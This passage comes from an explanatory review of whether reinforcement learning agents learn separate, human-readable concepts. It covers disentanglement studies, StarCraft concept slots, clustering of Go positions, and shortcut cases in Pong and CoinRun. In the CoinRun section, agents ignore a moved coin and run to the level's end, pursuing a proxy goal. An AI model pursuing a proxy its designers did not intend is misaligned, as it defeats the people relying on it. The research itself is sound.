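The same work tested whether the methods of the time had such biases. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, one for each combination of six variants of the variational autoencoder, seven sets of images, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A variational autoencoder is a kind of autoencoder that keeps its units close to a simple distribution, and a seed sets the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. The factors behind the images were known, so the researchers could score how well each model had separated those factors.

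The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. The researchers could not identify the good runs without labels, because neither the reconstruction error nor the other label-free scores tracked disentanglement reliably. Settings chosen on one data set and used on another did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance.

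The encoder produces a distribution for each unit. For most methods, increasing the penalty made samples from these distributions less correlated, as intended. But people usually take the mean of each distribution as the unit's value, and the means generally became more correlated.

These models are old and small, and they learned from still images instead of from play, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Choosing among runs is a more general difficulty. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) concluded that supervision, explicit or implicit, is needed overall.

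### What time and actions add

An agent sees its observations in order and knows which action it took between them, information that an unordered set of photographs lacks. This can restore identifiability, meaning that the data and the learning objective determine the concepts up to harmless changes such as reordering them.

In *Independently Controllable Factors*, each unit k has its own policy, and training rewards that policy for changing its unit and no other. The measure is called selectivity:

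sel(s, a, k) = average of |change in unit k| / (sum of |changes| over all units)

The average is over the possible next states when the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose an action moves an object one step to the right. If one unit encodes the horizontal position and another the vertical, only the first changes, and its selectivity is 1. Rotating the units by 45 degrees makes both change by the same amount, and the selectivity falls to 1/2. So selectivity can distinguish these two representations, while reconstruction and independence cannot.

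In the first experiment, an agent used four actions to push a small square around a 12 × 12 grid of pixels. An autoencoder trained with selectivity learned units for the square's horizontal and vertical positions, while a plain autoencoder reconstructed the image correctly but did not separate the two. In a second experiment, with two handwritten digits and eight actions, selectivity alone recovered all four coordinates. However, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) say in *From Pixels to Factors* that this approach had only limited success in aligning its units with the true coordinates of a grid.

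Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem based on a similar intuition in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and a remote control steers the robot. The tree never moves, the robot may run into the tree, and the ball may bounce off either. One can draw an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects at the next step. The remote control has one arrow, to the robot. But if one unit encodes the sum of the robot's and the ball's positions and another encodes the difference, the remote control affects both and needs two arrows. Units that mix objects tend to need more arrows, so a penalty on arrows can exclude them.

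The proof has two steps. First, if the factors' behaviour varies enough with the past and with the actions, all models that fit the data perfectly differ only by a linear mixing of their units. Second, the penalty removes this mixing, provided that the pattern of true arrows meets a certain condition. In the simplest Gaussian case, each learned unit then equals one true factor, apart from its scale and offset. Lachapelle and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data. A follow-up, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), also treats cases where the penalty removes only part of the mixing.

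BISCUIT (Lippe et al., 2023) assumes that at each step the agent either interacts with a factor or doesn't, but the method doesn't need to be told which. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives two conditions under which BISCUIT is guaranteed to find the factors. Every factor must have its own pattern of interactions, and n factors require at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten factors, for example, require at least five actions. If an agent always interacts with two factors at the same time, their patterns are the same and the guarantee no longer holds.

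Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing. Let T(x′ | x, a) be the probability that observation x′ follows x after action a, and let a₀ be the action of waiting. If action a affects only factor j, then

log [T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀)] = log [T(s′ⱼ | s, a) / T(s′ⱼ | s, a₀)]

All the other factors behave the same way whether the agent acts or waits, so they cancel, and the comparison depends only on the next value of factor j. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' method, Action-Controllable Factorization, trains classifiers to estimate these ratios. Their theorem shows that the learned units match the controllable factors one to one if, among other conditions, each action's effect shows up in at most one unit. The training objective doesn't impose that last condition, but they conjecture that the classifiers encourage it.

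DoorKey, the hardest of their test environments, is a pixel version of the key-and-door game. They measured how much of each factor's variation they could predict from each unit. A perfect method would score close to 1 for matched pairs of units and factors, and close to 0 for the strongest unmatched pairs. In DoorKey the scores were 0.565 and 0.250, averaged over five seeds. The method did better than earlier methods across the test environments, but a unit with these scores would be hard to name accurately in one word. Without the comparison to waiting, which is the method's central idea, the scores were 0.508 and 0.235. These differences are within the variation between seeds, so the comparison had no clear effect in this game.

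### What an ordinary agent lacks

These results don't apply to an agent that learns only from reward. The table lists the main conditions, though not every theorem requires all of them.

| Condition | Does an ordinary agent meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The learner knows the order of observations and the actions between them | Yes |
| The observation determines the value of every factor | Often not, because a wall or a limited view hides part of the world |
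| Every action keeps some probability of being tried | While the agent explores, but less so once its policy settles |
| Some action changes each factor without changing the others | For some factors only |
| One action leaves the world alone | In some environments |
| Training penalizes units that respond to many causes | Not unless a designer adds such a penalty |

The last row matters most. An ordinary agent has the time order and the actions, but nothing in its objective would turn them into separate units. The fourth row is a problem even for methods designed to learn separate units. In Taxi, another of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' environments, a passenger can move only by riding in the taxi, so the passenger's position never changes alone. An agent's own choices can also make factors change together.

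Even a recovered factor may not be a human concept, because the factors depend on what the agent can do. If the four actions in the pixel grid had moved the square diagonally, selectivity would be 1 for the diagonal coordinates and 1/2 for "horizontal" and "vertical", so the same objective would favour the coordinates that people find less natural. Factors that the agent can't influence may not appear at all. In DoorKey, the door doesn't move during an episode, and Action-Controllable Factorization did not recover its vertical position, although a person describing the scene would surely mention where the door is.

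Many useful concepts also depend on several factors rather than being separate causes themselves. For example, whether the agent is in danger may depend on the distance, strength and number of enemies. A method that perfectly separates these three factors will have no single unit for danger, so a person has to combine them. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, observes that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on which variables to choose. The identifiability theorems assume a set of true factors and address whether a learner can find them.

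The match between units and factors also leaves some freedom in how each unit represents its factor. In Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' theorem, each unit is a smooth, reversible function of its factor. For a factor such as distance, that function must either always rise or always fall, which meets the second condition for alignment and rules out the scrambled distance code described earlier. For a factor with separate values, such as the colour of a key, the function can relabel the values in any way that keeps them distinct.

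### Skills that share the same information

The same problem arises when an agent learns skills. A skill here is a way of behaving that the agent selects with a code Z, and agents can learn skills without any reward from a task. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) train an agent to maximize

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

I(S; Z) is the mutual information between states and skills, which measures how much the states an agent visits reveal about which skill it is using. The second term keeps the actions varied, and the third discourages skills that reach the same states through different actions. Any reversible recoding of Z leaves all three terms unchanged, because it only renames the same behaviours.

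If the code is a single number, this means that skill 3 could as well have been skill 7. If the code has several components, each component can also mix several factors. Suppose an agent can stand in the left or the right half of a room and turn a lamp on or off, and that its code has two yes/no components. Any assignment of one code to each of the four outcomes gives two bits of information, the maximum. But as with the key and the door, only 8 of the 24 possible assignments give each factor its own component. In one of the others, the first component determines which half the agent stands in. If the second is "yes", the lamp is on when the agent is on the right and off when it is on the left, and if it is "no", the reverse holds. Whether the lamp is on then depends on both components.

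DUSDi, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the objective so that these assignments no longer tie. It divides the state into parts S₁, S₂ and so on, gives each part its own skill component, and maximizes

Σᵢ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) ]

where S₋ᵢ stands for all the parts except the i-th, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With one component for the position and one for the lamp, the total is two bits. With the mixed code, the second component alone gives no information about the lamp, and the total falls to one bit. Hu and colleagues reported that their skills were disentangled, and that agents reusing them on later tasks did substantially better than agents with skills from earlier methods.

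DUSDi needs the state to be divided into factors beforehand, a criticism that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues make of a whole group of methods that includes it. DUSDi therefore carries a human division of the world over to the skills rather than discovering one. If a designer instead divided the room into "position" and "whether the lamp matches the position", the mixed code would score two bits under the objective and the natural one only one.

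Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) met the same limit when they modelled the abilities of human racing drivers and baseball batters in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*. They note that training units to be independent doesn't ensure that each one corresponds to a meaningful subskill. They therefore used a form of labelling, in which they asked experts for measurable signs of each subskill, such as smooth steering, and trained each part of the representation on its own measurements.

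In *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo (2020) first train policies on several tasks and then sort the states into a limited number of categories, called concepts. They choose the categories to minimize the information that the state still gives about the action once the category and the task are known. Their example is a driver with a rented car and two routes, one with a fuel station and the other with a charging point. The shorter route to a nearby city is best in any car, but the best route to a distant city depends on whether the car is electric, so the second task gives the agent a reason to distinguish the two kinds of car.

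This extends the φ_π* abstraction to many tasks by grouping two states together if the agent acts the same way in both in every task. Gomez and colleagues report that the learned categories correspond to intuitive ideas about objects and relative positions, and that a version that doesn't use the task fails to find them. But the tasks determine only which states are grouped together, and when several distinctions matter, a category may well be a combination such as "electric car with a flat tyre". Someone who wants a separate unit for each property still has to separate the combined properties.

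### Concept slots in StarCraft

ELV combines several of these objectives in one agent. Sun and colleagues tested it on teams that forage for food and teams that fight in StarCraft. Each agent has 16 concept slots. For each slot, the network uses the agent's history to compute two lists of 16 numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also computes a probability p that the concept is present. The slot's value is the average of the two lists, weighted by p and 1 − p.

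Training minimizes a sum of four losses:

L = L_TD + 0.1 · L_vae + 0.1 · L_rec + 0.05 · L_pred

- L_TD is the error in the team's estimated action values, which depends on reward.
- L_vae measures how well a short summary of all the agents' slots can rebuild the full state of the game, with a penalty that keeps the summary close to a standard Gaussian.
- L_rec measures how well each agent's slots can rebuild its own observation.
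- L_pred measures how well an agent's slots and its action predict its slots at the next step.

The agents also receive a bonus for reaching situations in which that prediction fails. This bonus encourages exploration and fades during training.

None of the three added losses requires one factor per slot. The networks that rebuild the state and the observation can undo any reversible mixing of the slots. The prediction loss uses time and actions, but it does not penalise the number of effects, and rotating the slots leaves its squared error unchanged. The part of the network that computes action values weighs each slot separately, so it may favour some divisions over others, but nothing makes those divisions match human concepts.

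ELV matched or beat the other methods on most of the tasks Sun and colleagues tried, and it performed just as well in foraging when the agents could see only two squares around them. Removing the observation decoder lowered performance on a map with six allied units against eight enemies but made little difference on another map. Reducing the number of slots to eight caused a sharp drop on one of the hardest maps. These comparisons measure win rates, which don't show whether a slot has a clear meaning.

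To name the slots, Sun and colleagues divided an agent's observation into features, such as "enemy 1" or "movement". For each slot and feature, they measured how strongly the rebuilt feature responds to a small change in the slot. They then matched each feature to a different slot so that the total response was as large as possible. In one trained model, on a map with three allied units and five enemies of a single type, this labeled 11 of the 16 slots.

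They then ran a concept intervention on each labelled slot, fixing p at 0 or 1 while the team played ten games. The unmodified team won all ten of its games.

| Slot | Label | Win rate with p = 0 | Win rate with p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C9 | enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| C11 | the agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| C14 | movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| C2 | enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C13 | enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
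| C4 | last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C5 | enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C0 | enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C12 | unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C15 | teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C6 | teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The large drops are good evidence that the team uses these slots. The small ones may be due to chance, since a team that wins 80% of its games would win ten in a row about 11% of the time. The five unlabelled slots have no reported interventions, so they may matter as much as the labelled ones.

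The interventions are much weaker evidence for the labels. If C9 meant only "enemy 3", switching it off should make the agents neglect that enemy and fight the others as before. A win rate can't distinguish this from a general breakdown, which could happen because fixing a slot may create combinations that never occurred in training. The labels also don't explain why the slot for enemy 3 matters so much more than the slot for enemy 5. The agents may depend on enemy 3 because of where it stands, or C9 may carry information beyond what its label describes, which is called leakage. Leakage is possible here because the slot's 16 numbers vary with the agent's history even when p is fixed at 1.

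Sun and colleagues present a chart of attributions, in which particular slots line up with particular features, as evidence that ELV has disentangled the observation. But attributions describe how the decoder uses a slot, and a slot that the decoder uses for only one feature can still depend on several, in which case it isn't disentangled. Suppose slot u holds the distance to enemy 1 and slot v holds the sum of the distances to enemies 1 and 2. The decoder gets the first distance from u and the second from v − u. Changing v alone then affects only the rebuilt distance to enemy 2, so v gets the label "enemy 2", even though its value also depends on the distance to enemy 1.

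The matching also pairs every feature with a slot, even when no slot fits it well, and gives each slot at most one label. A slot that responds to three enemies would be named after only one of them, which might not be the one with the strongest attribution if a different pairing made the total larger. Because the labels come from a single model, they don't show whether another random seed would divide the observation in the same way.

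Sun and colleagues also checked slot C2 of one agent against the state of enemy 1 over one full game. The slot's activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose when it came close again, and dropped sharply when it died. This pattern fits the labels "enemy 1", "enemy 1 is within reach" and "the agent is fighting enemy 1" about equally well. To choose between them, an experimenter would have to change the enemy's distance and health separately in the simulator and measure the slot's activation.

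## How does an agent's own experience tie separate things together?

Slot C2 in the StarCraft agents was hard to name partly because the agents approach enemies and fight them, so an enemy within reach is usually one they are fighting. Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, a reinforcement learning agent helps determine which situations it sees next through its actions. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that this can create correlations during training. For instance, as an agent gets better at reaching a goal, its position increasingly matches the goal's.

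Suppose a goal appears at the left or right end of a corridor with equal probability. The agent starts in the middle, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. An untrained agent moves at random. A trained agent walks straight to the goal, though it may still explore by walking to the wrong end in 5% of episodes. The table shows how often each combination of goal position and agent position occurs at the end of an episode.

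| Goal | Agent | Before training | After training, with exploration | After training, no exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | left | 25% | 47.5% | 50% |
| left | right | 25% | 2.5% | never |
| right | left | 25% | 2.5% | never |
| right | right | 25% | 47.5% | 50% |

The correlation between the goal's side and the agent's side is 0 before training. After training, it is 0.9 if the agent still explores and 1 if it doesn't, although the corridor hasn't changed. Once the agent stops exploring, a unit for "the goal is on the left" and a unit for "the agent is on the left" differ only at the start, when the agent is in the middle.

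The missing combinations matter because training averages errors over the states the agent visits. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that an agent with policy π spends in state s, and let ℓ(s) be the error that a unit causes there. Training then reduces

Σ_s d_π(s) · ℓ(s)

A state the agent never visits has a weight of zero, so nothing corrects the unit's value there. With exploration, the two rare combinations together have only a nineteenth of the weight of the two common ones. Agents that store old experience and keep training on it lose the rare combinations more slowly.

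A policy can also keep an agent out of whole regions of a game. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more reward than climbing to the top to rescue the kangaroo's child. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which introduced SCoBots, reports that agents therefore tend to stay at the bottom. These agents get little experience that could separate facts about monkeys from facts about the bottom floor.

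Correlations can also come from the environment. In the two best-documented cases, Pong and CoinRun, the factors were correlated before the agent had learned anything. These cases show how correlated experience affects an agent, but there is less evidence about correlations that the agent's own policy creates.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The program that controls the opponent makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the paddle's position shows almost exactly how high the ball is. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* recorded both positions every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the two heights. Since the agent moved at random, this correlation came from the opponent's program and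 not from a learned policy.

A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances, and a small neural network uses the results to choose an action. After training the network, the researchers converted it into a decision tree, which lets a person trace the steps leading to each action. The tree for Pong chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

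The researchers tested this in two modified versions of the game, one with an invisible opponent that still played and one with an opponent that stopped moving after returning the ball. With the opponent hidden, SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the game's images. Heat maps for the deep networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seemed a sensible basis for playing Pong, but these agents could not return a visible ball once the opponent was hidden.

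Hiding the opponent also produces a kind of screen the agent never saw in training, which could account for part of the drop. Stronger evidence comes from new SCoBots that the researchers trained after removing the opponent from the list of objects, along with some irrelevant concepts. These agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent. In ordinary Pong they scored 17.5 on average, out of a maximum of 21, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that had all the concepts, so the agents never needed the opponent's position. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

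People had defined every concept in these agents, so the meaning of "distance to the opponent's paddle" was clear. A reader could still wrongly suppose that the agent used it to aim past the opponent, when the agent was using the opponent's position in place of the ball's. If the agent had learned its own concepts, a unit's meaning could also have been ambiguous. A unit that makes the agent move up would fit "the ball is above my paddle" and "the opponent is above my paddle" about equally well in ordinary play.

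The researchers suggest that the agents preferred the paddle because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which makes the ball a less reliable signal. Flicker can't be the whole explanation, because Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found the same reliance on the paddle in an agent that didn't see the screen. In their version of Pong, the agent received six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and its speed in each direction.

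Soligo and colleagues penalized connections during training, especially those between distant neurons, and then deleted the weakest ones. This reduced the number of parameters from 435 to as few as 37, and the agent still had a perfect average score of 21. With so few connections left, it was easy to see that the network depended strongly on the opponent's position. New agents trained without that input could also win every game. Soligo and colleagues inferred from the opponent's program that a different opponent would defeat the first agents, but they did not report a test of this.

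Learned object detectors may make agents more likely to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) gave SCoBots a detector that had learned to find objects without labels, and it often missed the ball. They then turned the agents' networks into if-then rules. With a reduced set of concepts, the best rules scored 14.4 in Pong, compared with −7.6 for the same set-up with all the concepts. Removing concepts evidently made the policy easier to express as rules, but it's impossible to tell from a score in ordinary Pong whether an agent is following the ball or the opponent.

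### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" describe the same behaviour.

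Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers distinguished this from a failure of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

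An agent running to the right will bump into many coins, so counting the coins it collects can hide the problem. A follow-up titled *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was moved, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The follow-up also describes an agent that kept learning in the levels with moved coins without receiving any reward there. In one example, it went back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck. An agent can learn from this kind of experience that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but the method needs another source of information to determine which one the designer cares about.

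Training on 100,000 levels didn't solve the problem because the coin was at the end of every one. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became less likely to ignore the coin as its position in training became more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere in the level.

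These results concern the agents' behaviour, so they don't show what the agents' units represent. An agent could have a unit that accurately represents coins and still run to the end.

### Do varied levels make features readable?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to play CoinRun. In the third of its five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, they found features for objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the network so that later layers no longer received it. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

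The coin feature was coupled. It responded strongly to coins, but also to a small square in the corner of the image that turns white when the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen during play, so the examples that Hilton and colleagues used to interpret the feature gave no evidence of how it would respond to one there.

The network also estimates the agent's chance of success, and correlated objects make it hard to say what each contributes to that estimate. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate is the same, but an explanation would show the wall raising it in the first case and lowering it in the second. Hilton and colleagues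 offer this as their best guess for why some features seemed to push the estimate in the wrong direction.

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the features they could interpret detected objects, and that the arrangement of objects also varied between game levels. Later layers seemed to mix objects in ways that were hard to decipher. From this, they formed the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as the arrangement of objects, if and only if training varies enough at that level. They reasoned that a network can memorize a small set of game levels using details that don't matter elsewhere, but with more game levels, it needs features that also work in new ones.

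To test this, Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two networks for each. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether each feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table averages the results over the networks and, for readability, over both researchers.

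| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Lowest and highest rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so their training success did not reveal these differences. Readability and success on new levels rose at roughly the same point, which fits the proposed explanation.

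But the ratings were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the network's estimates rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and it doesn't seem to have been tested directly since. The later experiments with moved coins support a related claim, that varied training changes which goal an agent pursues, but they didn't measure whether its features were readable.

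Those experiments also suggest a limit to the hypothesis, because varied levels may make a feature easy to name even when the name is wrong. Even with 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. A researcher who sees a feature respond to coins will call it readable, whether or not it would respond to a coin in the middle of a level. The network once mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the shape was next to a wall.

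### Separating factors that vary together

Moving the coin works because the designer knows which two things to separate. When nobody knows, the training objective has to handle correlated factors, and the independence objectives described earlier can make the problem worse.

Dunion and colleagues built experiments in which the agent controls one of two objects, A or B, with equal probability. A is blue in 95% of episodes and green in the rest, and B is the reverse. The natural units are "which object" and "which colour", but they are far from independent, since each gives about 0.71 of a possible 1 bit of information about the other. If the second unit is instead "this object has its usual colour", it gives no information about which object is present, because it is true 95% of the time for both. Together with the first unit, it still determines the colour. An objective that rewards independence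 will therefore score this coupled unit higher than the simple one for colour.

The method of Dunion and colleagues, called CMID, penalizes conditional mutual information instead. This measures how much X and Y reveal about each other when Z is already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = average of log [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ]

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. For each unit z_n, CMID reduces

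I( z_n(t); all other units at t | z_n(t − 1), a(t − 1) )

where t is the current step and a(t − 1) is the previous action. The idea is that current factors are correlated because of what happened earlier. If one already knows a unit's past and the agent's actions, the other units should add nothing about its present value. In the example, once the colour at the last step is known, learning which object is present adds nothing about the colour now, so the natural units no longer incur a penalty.

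In this simplified case, the coupled unit doesn't incur one either, because whether the object has its usual colour also stays fixed during the episode. Conditioning therefore removes the bias against the natural units but gives no reason to prefer them. It can give a reason when something moves. Suppose one unit holds an object's position and another holds the position plus the colour. If the object moves unexpectedly, both units change, and each gives information about the other that the other's own past didn't. Separate units for position and colour avoid this overlap.

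Dunion and colleagues estimate the penalty by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell real sets of unit values from shuffled ones. A shuffled set combines one unit's value with the other units' values from a different moment that had a similar recent past. The agent's encoder learns to make the two kinds of set indistinguishable. In theory, the method should condition on the whole history of the unit and the actions, but using only the previous step worked well, and using two or three steps slowed learning.

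The experiments used four simulated control tasks. Objects A and B differed in shape, such as pole length, and required different policies. After training, the researchers reversed the colours, so that A was usually green and B usually blue. The table shows the average return immediately after this change, over five training runs, with standard errors. SVEA is the underlying learning algorithm, and TED is an earlier disentanglement method that assumes independent factors.

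| Task | SVEA alone | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 233 ± 25 | 577 ± 152 | 746 ± 78 |
| Make a two-legged figure walk | 461 ± 51 | 543 ± 115 | 794 ± 36 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 ± 123 | 755 ± 76 | 940 ± 19 |
| Make a one-legged figure stand | 686 ± 171 | 624 ± 167 | 826 ± 16 |

CMID had the highest average return on every task. Across this test and another in which colour became unrelated to the object, it raised returns by 77% on average compared with SVEA alone. A version that penalized ordinary mutual information did worse on the cart task, which supports conditioning. TED, the method based on independence, still had higher averages than SVEA alone on three of the four tasks, although the uncertainty is large.

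On the cart task, CMID also had a higher average return over 216 unfamiliar colours, at 692 against 220 for SVEA alone. However, it increased running time by 67%, and its performance deteriorated when the correlation was so strong that the object had its usual colour in 99% of episodes.

These returns show that the agents relied less on colour, but not that a person could say what each of their units represents. The usual measures of disentanglement assume independent factors, so Dunion and colleagues inspected heat maps instead. In the SVEA network, a single unit responded to many parts of the image, whereas CMID had units that responded to individual features such as the length of the pole. The researchers introduced the correlation with colour themselves, so the experiments don't show how well CMID handles correlations that an agent's own policy creates.

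If the policy never produces a combination, a penalty on the units can't replace the missing observations. Dunion and colleagues suggest combining their method with exploration that actively probes the environment. The agent in the corridor would then sometimes walk away from the goal on purpose, giving up some reward.

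## What is found when concepts are extracted from a trained agent?

Even an agent with varied experience may not represent each factor with its own neuron, because it may have to track more things than it has neurons. Anyone interpreting a trained network must therefore choose a unit to examine, such as a single neuron, a cluster of similar activation patterns, or a direction that combines many neurons. That choice partly determines how coupled or ambiguous the units are.

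### More features than neurons

A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting their activation patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. (A feature here is anything the network keeps track of, such as the presence of a ladder.) Suppose an agent has to register spikes, ladders and coins but has only two neurons to do it with. It can give each object its own direction in the plane formed by the two neurons, with 120 degrees between directions:

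spike = (1, 0), ladder = (−0.5, 0.87), coin = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer checks for an object by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that object's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative result with 0.

| On the screen | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Result for spike | Result for ladder | Result for coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spike | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
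| ladder | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| coin | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| spike and ladder | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one object at a time. When two objects appear together, each registers at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out, so superposition suits features that rarely occur together. But neuron 1 responds to all three objects, and neuron 2 responds to both ladders and coins. Objects that share a neuron need not have anything in common, whereas Unit A in the key-and-door game combined two factors because doing so was useful for the task.

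Superposition also differs from the rotated units discussed earlier. If two units each blend a ball's height with the room's brightness, a rotation can separate the two factors because there is a unit for each. But when two units represent three objects, no choice of two axes can give each object its own. Separating the objects requires a method that produces more units than the network has neurons.

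### Sixty-four clusters of Go positions

Clustering groups situations that produce similar activations across a whole layer, rather than interpreting neurons one by one. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) used it on agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the standard board is 19×19, so its results are suggestive at best.

The method, PRISM, starts with an ordinary trained agent and freezes its encoder, which turns each board position into 128 numbers, called activations. The k-means algorithm then places 64 centres among the recorded activations and assigns each position to the nearest one. A new policy learns to play with the cluster number as its only input. The analyst chooses the layer, the number of clusters and the random seed that determines where the centres start.

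To test whether the clusters matter, Pravetz replaced the cluster number of each of 500 positions with each of five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. The clusters clearly drive the new policy, as expected, since it receives no other description of the board. The figure mostly reflects how often two clusters lead to different moves. It isn't evidence that the original agent, which never received a cluster number, divides positions in this way.

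Clusters also differed in importance. Pravetz replaced the policy's moves in one cluster at a time with random legal moves. For cluster 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common cluster, which covered 33.0%, the win rate fell only to 90.6%.

A person who wanted to name cluster 16 would have to hope that it was more than an accident of the fit. Pravetz refitted the clusters to the same activations with three different seeds and compared the results using two measures. The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of positions. Two fits agree on a pair if both put it in one cluster or both split it up. With R for the share of pairs on which they agree, and E for the share expected by chance,

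adjusted Rand index = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Identical fits score 1, and unrelated fits score about 0. The refits scored 0.214.

Normalised mutual information measures how much a position's cluster in one fit reveals about its cluster in the other. It divides the shared information by the average information in the two sets of clusters, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The refits scored 0.587.

An idealised case shows how the two scores can differ so much. Suppose Go positions fall into 16 broad groups of equal size, and every fit finds these groups but splits each into four clusters at random. The cluster number carries 6 bits of information, of which two fits share 4, so their normalised mutual information is 0.67. But two positions in the same cluster in one fit have a one-in-four chance of sharing a cluster in the other, so the adjusted Rand index is 0.24. PRISM's scores are both a little lower.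 The comparison is rough because PRISM's clusters were far from equal in size, but its scores are consistent with refitting preserving the broad groups and mostly not the individual clusters.

The refits disagreed about which positions belong together. Arbitrary numbering of the clusters can't explain the score of 0.214, because both measures ignore numbering. This counts against Pravetz's more favourable view that a cluster's number is arbitrary but its strategic content is not. Pravetz recommends fixing the seed or selecting stable clusters. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but it doesn't make one set of clusters more meaningful than another. A unit can therefore drive behaviour without having a stable meaning.

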